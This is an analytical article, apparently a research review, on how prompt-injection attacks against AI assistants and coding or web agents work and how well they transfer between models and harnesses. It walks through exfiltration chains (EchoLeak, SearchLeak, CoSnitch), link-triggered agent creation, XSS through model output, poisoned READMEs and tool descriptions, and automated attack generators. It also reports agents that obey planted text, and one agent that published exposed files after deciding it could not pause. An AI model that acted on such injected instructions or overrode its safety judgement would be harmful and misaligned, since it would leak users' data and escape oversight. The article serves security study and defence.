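| Displaying the image | Reference-style Markdown | Ordinary image markup | Moving to Microsoft 365 means switching to the reference style |
| Getting past the CSP | Teams fetches any address | One signed Camo address per character | The whole route, because neither product's CSP allowed the other's relay |

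The last row would take the most work to adapt. An attacker adapting EchoLeak to GitHub would have to discover the trick with the signed addresses, which the researcher at Legit Security found only after long thought. In the other direction, the list of signed addresses would be useless, so the attacker would have to search Microsoft's allowed domains for a relay, as Aim did.

Even within one product, an attacker may have to rebuild the chain after a fix. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a new attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a year after EchoLeak, in which the researchers replaced three of the links:

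- **The way in.** The attacker sends a link to Copilot's search page with a prompt inside the address. Copilot treats the prompt as instructions and runs it when the victim opens the link.
- **The display.** Microsoft now wrapped the answer in a code block, so that the browser would show any image tag as plain text. But it did this only once the answer was complete. While the answer was still arriving piece by piece, the browser treated the tag as real and requested the image.
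- **The relay.** Bing's image search fetches any picture address it receives, and the CSP allowed Bing.

Bing was already on the list of allowed domains that Ravia published in 2025. That July, Microsoft wrote that it responds to each report by fixing the specific issue and looking for variants. SearchLeak suggests that variants are difficult to find when the list has dozens of entries and any of them might offer a service that fetches addresses. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record for SearchLeak, rates it critical but scores it at 6.5, lower than EchoLeak, partly because the victim has to click. According to the record, nobody had exploited the flaw, and Microsoft had fully mitigated it by June 4.

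A stricter CSP does not help if the application's own server makes the request. In Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, the data left through the function Copilot uses to read web pages. The browser never contacted the attacker's server, so the CSP did not apply. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches in August 2026.

### Links and clicks as the way in

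SearchLeak and CoSnitch both began with a link that ran a prompt. The security company Zenity Labs found that a similar link in ChatGPT could create an agent, and named the flaw AgentForger. The flaw was in the builder for Workspace Agents, which sets up an agent from a user's description in a chat and connects it to services such as Outlook, Slack or Google Drive.

The builder's web address could include a starting prompt, and the page submitted that prompt as soon as it loaded. The victim had to be logged in, have access to Workspace Agents and have already connected at least one service. After one click on the attacker's link, the builder followed the prompt to create an agent, attach the victim's connected services and change Outlook's approval setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask". It then published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes.

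The builder also started a preview, which acted on the victim's real accounts. From then on, the attacker could email tasks to the agent, which would carry them out and email back the results, even if the victim closed the page.

Web developers call this type of flaw cross-site request forgery (CSRF). A link or page from an attacker makes the victim's browser send a request to a site where the victim is logged in, and the site treats the request as the victim's own. Training a model to distrust instructions in documents and emails would probably not help, because the builder received the attacker's prompt as if the user had typed it.

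Zenity Labs traces the attack to two design decisions. The page ran a prompt from a link without asking the user, and the same prompt could change the security settings. Zenity reported the flaw on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on June 8. If changing the approval settings required a separate confirmation that the builder could not give, an attacker who found another way in could do much less.

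A browser agent can also be triggered by a forged click. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model work in the user's browser. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click was genuine. Another extension could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", this happened silently. The attacker needs an extension in the victim's browser, which is harder to arrange than getting someone to open a link.

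### Model output treated as trusted HTML

An image tag can only request a file. If an interface inserts the model's answer into the page as HTML without restrictions, the answer can also contain a script, which the browser will run as part of the site. This is called cross-site scripting (XSS). Developers have long known to neutralise user input before displaying it, but they may not think to do the same with a model's answer, even though an attacker can often control part of it.

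The security company Quarkslab used this flaw to take over an administrator's account during a test of a client's live system. To protect the client, it described the attack using a rebuilt version of the system, a fictional medical assistant. The researchers first noticed that the chatbot would repeat an image they gave it and that the page would display it. They then asked the chatbot to repeat a piece of HTML containing a script. It did, and the browser ran the script because the site had no proper CSP.

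At this point the researchers could attack only themselves, since the script ran in their own conversation. Three ordinary mistakes in the website made it dangerous to others:

1. Scripts on the page could read the session cookie, the token that proves a user has logged in.
2. Each conversation had a predictable web address.
3. The server did not check whether the person opening a conversation was its owner.

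An attacker could therefore put the script in their own conversation and send a link to that conversation to a doctor or an administrator. When that person opened the link, the script sent their cookie to the attacker, who could then log in as them. With an administrator's cookie, the attacker controlled the whole platform.

In this attack, the model only repeated text that a user had asked it to repeat, so a different model would have made the site safer only if it had refused. Quarkslab used a custom model in the rebuilt version because the original model was no longer available, so the demonstration doesn't show how often current models would comply.

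Quarkslab's main recommendation is to treat every answer as untrusted and encode it, which means replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML so the browser shows them as text. A strict CSP and an ownership check on conversations would each have stopped the attack at another point. The encoding has to happen before any part of the answer reaches the page. In SearchLeak, Microsoft's code block would have neutralised the image tag, but Copilot added the block after the browser had already sent the request.

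## Why does an exploit for one application fail in another?

Many attacks are hard to transfer to another application because they work only if several steps succeed in sequence, and the new application can change the odds of each step. For example, an attacker who wanted to use EchoLeak on GitHub's assistant would have had to rebuild most of the attack.

### The chain as a product

An indirect injection that works through a tool has to get past five points:

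- The application reads the planted text into the prompt ($R$).
- The model obeys and writes the tool request the attacker wants ($M$).
- The tool exists and accepts the arguments ($T$).
- The harness authorises the request ($H$).
- The effect gets out, for example because an email reaches an outside address ($E$).

The probability of harm is the product

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(R)\,P(M \mid R)\,P(T \mid R,M)\,P(H \mid R,M,T)\,P(E \mid R,M,T,H).$$

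Each factor is the chance that the attack gets past one point, given that it got past all the earlier ones, so a tester has to measure each factor only on the runs that reached that point. The formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

Suppose three email assistants run the same model, and an attacker sends each the same email asking it to forward an invoice.

| Assistant | Text is read | Model obeys | Tool accepts | Harness authorises | Effect gets out | Harm |
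|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sends mail at once | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 26% |
| B asks the user, who approves 5% of such requests | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.3% |
| C has no tool for sending mail | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | – | – | 0% |

The model follows the email's instructions equally often in all three applications, so testing the model alone would suggest that they are equally dangerous. The same model would look safe if only C were tested.

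The difference between B and C matters more than it seems because attackers can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ emails succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance for a single email. With ten emails, this chance is 95% for A and 12% for B. With a hundred, B reaches 73%, while C stays at zero. In practice, the attempts on B would not be independent, since a user who keeps seeing strange requests might become suspicious, or get tired and start approving everything.

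Researchers rarely report each factor separately, but *IterInject* (2026) measures two steps of a data theft, fetching private data and sending it out. With the model MiniMax, the planted text got the agent to fetch the data in 75.0% of cases and to send it out in 44.5%. With GLM, the rates were 25.0% and 22.7%. The agent fetched the data much less often with GLM, but when it did, it also sent the data out about 91% of the time, compared with about 59% with MiniMax.

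Attacks have also become longer. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides published incidents into stages and finds that most attacks from 2023 had two or three, while some later ones had five. A longer chain can do more damage, but each added stage is another place where the attack can fail in a different product.

The invented example keeps the model's chance of obeying at 0.3 in all three assistants. In practice that chance could differ between them, because the harness writes most of the prompt as well as handling the model's answer. Experiments that vary the harness while keeping the model and the attack fixed can show whether it does.

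### The same repository in two coding agents

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports an experiment on coding agents that set up software projects. The agent reads a project's documentation and installs the packages it lists. Installing a package can run its code, so an attacker who can edit the README may be able to run code on the user's machine without adding malicious code to the project.

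In one of Bagmar and Saraf's attacks, the README told the agent to use an additional registry (a server that hosts packages) that the attacker controlled. The registry's package was a harmless stand-in that recorded the names of the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. They counted the attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything. They gave identical copies of the project to Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, with the same Claude models in both. In one version the registry had a local address, on the user's own machine, and in the other an external web address.

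| Model and registry | Caught in Claude Code | Caught in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, local address | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8, external address | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, local address | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, external address | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Claude Code was much safer than the other harness with Opus and the local address, but less safe with Sonnet and the external address. Which harness is safer therefore depends on the rest of the setup, as does the attack's chance of success against each model.

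Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to an approval checkpoint. Claude Code is built to pause before it runs a command, while Copilot CLI, with the settings they used, runs the command and reports afterwards. They argue that the pause gives the model a chance to act on anything suspicious it has found. In the runs where Opus refused, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected secrets. Sonnet had the same pause but mostly relied on the README, so a checkpoint helps only if the model uses it to check the package.

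The researchers attribute the reversal to security guidance in Copilot CLI's system prompt, which they think led the model to distrust an unfamiliar outside domain. The same guidance did little against a local address, which looks like a developer's own test server.

Both explanations are plausible, but Bagmar and Saraf didn't test them. They compared whole products, without removing the checkpoint from one or copying the system prompt into the other. They also ran both products non-interactively, so nobody could answer an approval request. If the checkpoint made the difference, it did so by changing the model's behaviour, not because a person refused. In terms of the formula, the harness changed $P(M \mid R)$, which was constant in the invented example.

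Smaller differences between harnesses can matter too. In another set of attacks, the README gave a slightly wrong package name, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`. Sonnet avoided the wrong name in 55 of 60 runs in Copilot CLI but only 37 of 60 in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf explain that Claude Code tended to run the README's install command as written, while Copilot CLI first rewrote the project's list of packages.

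Switching harnesses doesn't stop an exploit if neither harness has the relevant safeguard. When a project asked for package versions with published security flaws, all nine combinations of harness and model in the study installed them in every one of 30 runs. None of the harnesses looked the versions up in a vulnerability database. Bagmar and Saraf then wrote a program of about 400 lines that checks each install command before Claude Code runs it. The program caught ten of the eleven attacks they tested, including this one, but they designed it with those attacks in mind, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

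The samples are small. Ten catches in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, and nine catches in 30 runs are compatible with a rate of about 17% to 48%. Those ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the harnesses is very unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The registry attacks also repeat one project many times, so they show how stable the result is for that project but not how it would vary across others.

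### What the harness lets through

HarnessSecurity-Bench gives better evidence on authorisation because it changes one setting at a time inside the same product. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 40 harnesses for ten kinds of security setting, then chose their six coding agents from that survey. They tested nine of these settings in 2,500 trials, ten for each combination of task, harness and setting.

One trial can include several checks on the attacker's goals and on the agent's legitimate work. The attack success rate (ASR) in this study is the share of attack checks that succeeded, not the share of trials.

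The overall rise in ASR with automatic approval, from 29.2% to 95.6%, hides large differences between the harnesses:

| Harness | ASR with approval requests | ASR with automatic approval | Legitimate checks passed with approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 81.7% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| gptme | 45.0% | 100% | 66.9% |
| Claude Code | 43.3% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 3.3% | 100% | 94.6% |
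| GitHub Copilot | 1.7% | 86.7% | 60.8% |
| Qwen Code | 0% | 90.0% | 50.0% |

With automatic approval, the attacks worked almost everywhere. When the tools requested approval, the same attacks on the same model mostly succeeded in Codex CLI but never in Qwen Code. This closely resembles the difference between assistants A and B.

A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the approval requests in place of a human, so the rates for real users could be quite different. But it used the same criteria for every harness, which suggests the spread comes from the harnesses themselves. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the spread. My best guess is that the products ask for approval of different actions, so some harmful requests never reached the reviewer in Codex CLI.

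GitHub Copilot and Qwen Code had low rates partly because they got less done. When they had to ask for approval, both agents passed far fewer of the checks on their legitimate work. Gemini CLI stopped nearly all the attacks and still passed 94.6% of the checks on its legitimate work.

Network isolation acts on the last factor by removing the connection through which stolen data would leave. It stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also caused the agents to fail 162 legitimate checks. Of these, 161 involved work that needed the network, such as downloading packages, while results on local code hardly changed. Read-only mode likewise caused failures almost entirely in work that required the agent to save something. Each setting removed an ability that both the attacker and the user needed.

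Protections with the same name can differ greatly in effectiveness between products. Restricting which paths the agent could write to reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, but in Claude Code the ASR was still 97.5%. A list of permitted commands reduced the ASR from 100% to 23.3% in Claude Code but only to 95% in gptme. In Qwen Code, the harness rejected a malicious script that was not on the list, but the agent then ran the script through Python, which was permitted.

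Users' settings can also affect whether an exploit works. An exploit that succeeds on one developer's computer may fail on a colleague's copy of the same product. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten settings in 40 harnesses and confirmed 205 cases in which a harness had one of them. In 109 of these, the user had to turn the setting on. Excluding automatic approval, which is a risk rather than a protection, 83 of 175 protections (47%) were opt-in. For another 112 combinations of harness and setting, mostly in closed-source products, they could not establish whether the setting existed or was on by default.

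### How the prompt changes what the model does

How a product lays out its prompt can matter as much as its approval rules. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu et al., 2025) studied attacks hidden in tool descriptions. Coding agents let users connect third-party tools, and the harness puts each tool's description in the prompt, even if it is irrelevant to the user's request. A malicious description can include an instruction to run a command with the agent's own shell tool.

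Xie and colleagues rebuilt five coding products from leaked copies of their system prompts and tool definitions, and ran them all on Claude 4 Sonnet. They tested each attack on 100 combinations of a malicious command and an ordinary user request. Handwritten descriptions from earlier work succeeded 78% of the time against the rebuilt Copilot and Trae, 38% against Cursor, 35% against Cline and 20% against Windsurf. Since all five used the same model, the differences came from the prompts and tools.

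Xie and colleagues then had another model write and revise the descriptions automatically. When this model could read the target's internal prompt, the attacks succeeded in 70% of cases on average, after practice on only two user requests. Without the prompt, the average fell to 20%, and the rate for Trae and Windsurf was 1% or less. Similar prompts that the researchers found online gave an average of 71%, so an attacker doesn't need an exact copy.

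Tool descriptions written to attack Copilot succeeded 85% of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet, after being refined on eight requests. When Xie and colleagues kept Copilot's prompt but switched the model to GPT-5, Grok-4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, success fell to 1% or less. Descriptions written for Cline, by contrast, still succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-5. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to Copilot's layout, which runs all the tool descriptions together in one unstructured line. They think the attack had become tuned to how one model processes that line.

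Tuning can't fully explain the failures, because the success rate of the handwritten descriptions, which nobody had tuned to Copilot or to Claude, also fell from 78% to 1% or less when the model changed. Something about Copilot's prompt seems to have made the other models ignore this sort of attack. The layout is an obvious candidate, but nobody has tested it by rerunning the same attacks with a cleaner layout for Copilot's tools.

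The rebuilt products were also easier to attack than the real ones. The tailored descriptions succeeded 87% of the time in the rebuilt versions and 50% in the real products. For the handwritten descriptions, the rates were 50% and 2%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the real products have defences that don't appear in the leaked prompts. Even a good copy of an application's prompt, together with its model, is therefore not enough to predict how the application will behave.

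### Why the harness matters more for stronger models

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models in up to five coding harnesses on 212 tasks that each contained a risk. Some of the dangerous instructions came from the user, and others from files or other material the agent read. Each task had a harmless twin that required similar work. Because an agent that is bad at its job can look safe, a task counted towards a system's score only if the system completed the twin in all four attempts. The system then attempted the risky version four times, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt was harmful.

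In the strongest example, GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, and on 77.0% in Codex. It completed 96.2% of the matching harmless tasks in both harnesses, so competence does not explain the difference.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the choice of harness matters more for stronger models than for weaker ones. Qwen3.5-4B, the weakest model in the study, did harm on 89.4% to 97.7% of tasks, depending on the harness, while Qwen3.8-Max, a much stronger model, did harm on 18.7% to 33.3%. The weaker model's rate was already so high that a harness could do little to raise it, and counting the worst of four attempts pushed the rate even closer to 100%.

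The conclusion fits the relative differences in these rates better than the absolute ones. Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 20.9% to 28.7%, a gap of 7.8 percentage points, which is slightly smaller than the gap for Qwen3.5-4B. As a share of each model's lowest rate, however, the gap was more than a third for Opus and less than a tenth for Qwen3.5-4B. Feng and colleagues base their conclusion on individual tasks, where a stronger model more often did harm in one harness and not in another.

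The transcripts suggest that one cause is the harness's instructions to the model. Codex's instructions tell the model to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while the Mini-SWE-agent and Pi harnesses have no such guidance. In one Codex run, a user asked the model Kimi-K3 to let people download support files without logging in. The model noted that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that the harness had turned off approval requests and told it to work autonomously, so "stopping to ask for confirmation isn't really an option", and it published the files. In another Codex run with the same request, the model decided that the instruction to work autonomously didn't override its judgement about safety, and stopped.

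A weaker model might never have noticed the danger, leaving the harness's instructions nothing to override. This fits the general finding, but Codex isn't the worst harness for every model, since Qwen3.8-Max did less harm in Codex than in Claude Code.

Feng and colleagues ran Claude Code without permission checks and Codex without approvals or its built-in sandbox, so in those two harnesses the chance of authorisation was close to 1 for anything the container allowed. The differences they found must come mostly from the prompt, the tools and how the harness manages the conversation. Large differences appeared both when Zhu and colleagues changed what the harness allowed and when Feng and colleagues measured mostly what the model chose to do.

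### Assistants and web agents

Most of this evidence comes from coding agents, which have unusually powerful tools and read a lot of text from strangers. Two studies suggest that the harness matters in other applications too.

In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose assistants on 128 cases, such as installing an extension or issuing a refund, each containing a malicious instruction. GLM-5.2 carried out the attacker's goal in 54.7% of runs in the harness OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. Of the four models they ran in all three harnesses, GLM-5.2 was the safest in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two. A buyer who relied on safety scores from one harness could therefore choose the wrong model for another.

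In one case, GLM-5.2 gave away newly issued credentials in OpenClaw but refused the same request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses differ in how they show the model where text came from and what the user has authorised, but they caution that individual runs like these don't establish the cause. GLM-5.2 identified a security risk in 92.2% of its OpenClaw runs, so noticing the danger did not reliably stop attacks. A language model judged the outcomes, and it agreed with programmed checks on attack success in about 90% of a sample. Its judgments are too imprecise to measure small differences, but the errors are unlikely to account for a gap of 42 points.

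*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate websites, using every combination of six harnesses and seven models. It measured how often an agent avoided an unsafe action that it was capable of carrying out. With GPT-4o, this defence rate was 83.8% in the harness Agent-E and 42.9% in Skyvern 2.0. Across all the results, the harness, the model and the combination of the two each had a statistically significant effect.

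How well a model resists attacks depends partly on the harness it runs in. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall defence rate of the seven models, but it did worse than GPT-4o in Agent-E. The product formula still holds in such cases, but its factors are specific to each pair of model and harness, so a tester can't reuse a model's factor from another application.

A new version of the same product can also change whether an exploit works. Instructions planted in web pages succeeded in 8.0% of cases in Skyvern 1.0 and 39.8% in Skyvern 2.0, averaged over the seven models. Skyvern 2.0 was the most capable of the six harnesses at ordinary tasks, so a web page that failed to hijack the old version might well have hijacked the new one.

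Some of the unsafe actions needed no planted instruction. On one page, a form for choosing courses had a field for a credit card number, and agents sometimes filled it in because it looked like part of the task. In the harness SeeAct, attacks using pages like this succeeded 50.0% of the time, about as often as those using pages with an explicit injection. The second factor in the formula is therefore the chance that the model takes the harmful action, whether or not a planted instruction prompted it. Wu, Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to the harnesses not checking whether an action is necessary for the user's goal.

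### When the exploit survives

Some attacks do work across harnesses. *EVOMAL* (2026) examines coding agents that save reusable "skills" for later tasks. The researchers planted malicious skills and measured whether the agent would write the same malicious code into a new skill. The same payload worked in a small research harness, OpenHands, and Claude Code.

The set-up removed most of the obstacles an exploit would normally meet in a different product. All three agents received the same planted skills from the same precomputed search results, so they were equally likely to read the text. The researchers also turned off permission prompts in Claude Code. The outcome therefore depended mainly on whether the model would copy the code, and the main comparison used the same model in all three agents. The result shows that the wording did not depend on one harness's prompt, but it is weak evidence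 of how often the attack would succeed in three products with their own search systems and approval rules.

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports a similar result for text planted in the files that tell a coding agent how to behave in a project. The researchers developed the text on OpenHands and reused it in other coding harnesses with the same model, where it still worked at rates that varied by harness. Coding agents typically read such files and can install packages, so an attack that needs only those two features depends on little that another harness might lack.

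Few studies have taken a finished exploit from one product, such as an email assistant, and tried it unchanged on an unrelated one, such as a shopping chatbot, with the model held fixed. When Abdelnabi and colleagues moved attacks from their email assistant to other tasks, they paraphrased some of them first. Most experiments compare products of the same kind, often with the attack adapted to each, which probably makes exploits look more portable than they are. No experiment is needed to show that an email asking for a `send_email` tool will fail in a chatbot that has none, as it did in assistant C. Experiments would be more useful for pairs of products that share only some of their tools, where the formula can't predict the result until somebody measures the factors.

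## Which parts of an attack do transfer?

An attacker who has broken one product can reuse some of that work against another. The reusable part may be the wording of the planted text, a string tuned by a program, a model trained to write attacks, or knowledge of a flaw in code that both products share. Most experiments on reuse change the model but keep the application the same.

### Wording that works on many models

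*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios was a conversation already under way, with one slot for the participant's text. In one scenario, for example, a user had asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. An attempt succeeded if the text made the model carry out a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, also leave any sign of the attack out of its final reply. Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

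The organisers then replayed successful attacks on the other models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

Models respond differently each time, and many attacks failed even when the organisers replayed them on the model they had originally broken. A transfer rate of around 50% may therefore mean that an attack works almost as well on a new model as on the original one. However, the 44 attacks that broke Opus cover only 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, and these may be the ones where every model is easy to fool.

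*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* found a similar asymmetry. The benchmark tests agents on copies of six popular websites, and an attack succeeds if the agent clicks a planted button or link. Out of 630 combinations of task and planted text, 80 succeeded against GPT-5 and 273 against DeepSeek-R1. Of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, 88.8% also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but only 26.0% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5.

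This asymmetry is less informative than it looks. Both models faced all 630 combinations, so the two percentages describe the same 71 shared failures:

$$\frac{71}{80} = 88.8\%, \qquad \frac{71}{273} = 26.0\%.$$

This measure will always make attacks on the stronger model of any pair seem to transfer better. But the two models share more failures than the roughly 35 ($80 \times 273/630$) we would expect if their failures were unrelated. Some attacks therefore do work on both models for a common reason, though that reason may lie in the web page rather than the wording. Of GPT-5's 80 failures, 77 involved a button and three a link.

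Neither study shows transfer across applications, because both keep the scenario fixed when they change the model. In the competition, the planted text always reached the model, and participants could read the conversation and knew the exact tool call they had to produce. The replays therefore measure almost only $P(M \mid R)$, the chance that the model follows text it has read. The organisers describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since real attackers usually know much less about the target.

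### The same wording in a different place

TRAP also includes a few small experiments that change the page but not the model. In one, the researchers planted 35 texts in a copy of Gmail, once with a button and once with a link. The button versions succeeded 46% of the time on both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-OSS-120B, and 66% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The link versions succeeded 6% of the time on the first two models and 9% on Gemini. A persuasive paragraph could therefore lose most of its effect when an attacker moves it from a site that lets users create buttons to one that only allows links, even if the same agent uses both sites.

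The position of the planted text mattered too. On a copy of LinkedIn, the user asked the agent to check a candidate's profile to find out where the candidate could legally work. Averaged over three open models, planted text succeeded 52% of the time in the profile's "About" section and 4% in an unrelated feed post.

Small changes in wording can also adapt an attack to a task. The researchers took the two most vulnerable tasks and changed at most a fifth of each planted text, replacing general phrases such as "this content" with a mention of what the user had asked for. The success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on the calendar site and from 6.7% to 16.7% on the food delivery site. The samples are small, but the result suggests that a generic text that fails in an application can succeed there after light editing.

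The competition offers some evidence that attack templates can transfer. Its organisers grouped successful attacks with nearly identical text, and the largest group contained 63 attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All came from one participant, who used a template with a fake control panel and a claim that the model is inside a simulation. The participant needed to change only a sentence or a few words each time, presumably to name the new goal.

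This is the competition's strongest evidence of transfer across applications, because the scenarios involved different tools and tasks. But the group contains only successes, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* doesn't report how many times the template failed, so the template's reliability in a new scenario is unknown.

Even general techniques varied in success between types of agent. The organisers ranked strategies by success rate separately for agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a screen. Only one strategy, attaching a harmful shell command to a harmless one, appeared in the top three for more than one type. Participants chose which strategies to try and where, so the rankings partly reflect their habits.

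### Strings tuned by a program

A program can also search for wording. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares two search methods on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel booking and Slack messaging. After each run, a program inspects the simulated accounts and files to check whether the attacker's action took place.

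The first method, GCG, needs access to the model's weights. It places 15 tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it, then repeatedly replaces those tokens to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the instruction. The result is mostly gibberish. The second method, TAP, needs only the model's responses. One model writes several injections in readable text, another scores the target's responses, and the first revises the most promising injections.

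GCG's strings rarely worked outside the model family they were tuned on. Hofer and colleagues took strings that had succeeded on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them unchanged on seven other models. The strings succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest success rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the strings came from one source model, so strings tuned on several models at once might do better.

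TAP had more success with transfer between tasks. Its single-task version writes an injection for one user request and one attacker goal. Its universal version writes a wrapper for any goal, developed on 18 request-goal combinations from three of the four areas. The wrapper did as well as the tailored injections, with 45.2% against 44.6% on Qwen3-4B and 4.7% against 4.5% on GPT-5. TAP searched separately against each model, so this doesn't contradict the GCG result.

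Hofer and colleagues suggest that a wrapper can work across tasks partly because the prompt already contains the tools' names and descriptions. The planted text only has to get the model to use those tools for the attacker's goal. Finding such a wrapper takes a capable attacker, however. When GPT-5-mini wrote the injections instead of GPT-5, the success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7% for the universal wrapper, but only from 44.6% to 36.6% for tailored injections.

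Hofer and colleagues left travel booking out of the practice set to test the wrapper in an unfamiliar area. It did almost as well there as elsewhere on Qwen3-4B, but it never worked there on GPT-5. They conclude that the wrapper had become too closely fitted to the practice areas. Travel may also be a harder area for attackers, since a plain instruction succeeded only 4.7% of the time there, which leaves little room to measure a decline.

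The injections suggest another explanation. Against Qwen3-4B, a fake order from a system administrator was often enough, and such an order fits a travel agent as well as a banking assistant. GPT-5 tended to ignore these orders. The injections that worked on it looked like part of the task, such as payment details inside a bill the user had asked about, or a step supposedly required before the calendar would accept a new event.

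A fake bill is of little use for attacking an application that never handles bills. If the pattern holds for other models, training them to resist obvious orders will push attackers towards wording that transfers less well between applications, though it may still work on many models.

*Learning to Inject* tests both kinds of change. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a small model to write short strings that make GPT-5-nano obey a planted instruction. They then tried the strings on other models. One test kept the attacker's goal the same and varied the user's request across 16 banking tasks. The other varied both the goal and the request across eight cases from all four AgentDojo areas.

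| Target model | Success with one fixed goal, banking only | Success with new goals and areas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5-nano (the source model) | – | 10.0% |

In the table, strings seem to work better when more things change, which is hard to believe. The most likely explanation is that the first column depends on a single attacker goal, which may have been difficult. The two columns therefore can't show how much a change of goal or area weakens the attack.

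The last row is more useful because the model stays the same. The strings succeeded in 10.0% of runs on GPT-5-nano. RL-Hammer, a rival method trained on 114 banking tasks, reached 25.0%, succeeding in both banking cases and failing in all six cases from other areas. Eight cases are too few to estimate a rate, but RL-Hammer looks much more like an attack that depends on its setting than one that works anywhere.

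The attacks that transferred often disrupted the user's own task. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 50% of users' tasks without an attack and 6.7% with the transferred strings. Users are more likely to investigate an assistant that stops completing their tasks.

### Models that learn to attack

An attacker can also reuse the model that writes the injections instead of the injections themselves. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to write injections. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and the untrained model had none against GPT-5.6-Terra, a recent OpenAI model. They therefore trained it against three targets of increasing difficulty: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. The trained model broke 45.0% of test cases on Terra within ten tries, but only 1.6% when they skipped Luna in training.

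All the practice tasks came from the GitHub part of AgentDyn, a benchmark that also covers shopping and daily life. The researchers then tested the attacker on all three parts, against Terra and six models it had never practised on. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of ten injections succeeded.

| Target model | GitHub | Daily life | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (used in training) | 58.3% | 45.0% | 31.7% |
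| GPT-6-Luna | 80.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 46.7% | 35.5% | 25.0% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 43.9% | 20.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 25.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 94.4% | 97.0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 80.0% | 97.5% | 82.8% |

The attacker had some success in every area on every model. For comparison, AgentDyn's standard fixed injection scored 0% on five of the six new models and 3.6% on the other, SecOPD, which had special training against injections.

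The drop in the attacker's success rate outside GitHub varied widely. There was no drop on DeepSeek-v4-flash, but on GPT-6-Luna the rate fell from 80.0% to 15.0% in the shopping tasks. The change of area may not explain all of that drop, because the GitHub test used the same cases as the training.

The attacker also worked on AgentDojo without further training. Against Terra, it succeeded within ten tries in 29.9% of cases, with rates ranging from 17.7% in the office tasks to 91.4% in Slack. Both the fixed injection and the untrained attacker scored zero.

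This is evidence that skill at writing attacks transfers. It doesn't show that an individual attack does, because the attacker model writes a new injection for each case, based on the user's request, the material the agent will read and the attacker's goal. A stranger who emails someone's assistant usually doesn't know what the user will ask, and may not get ten tries.

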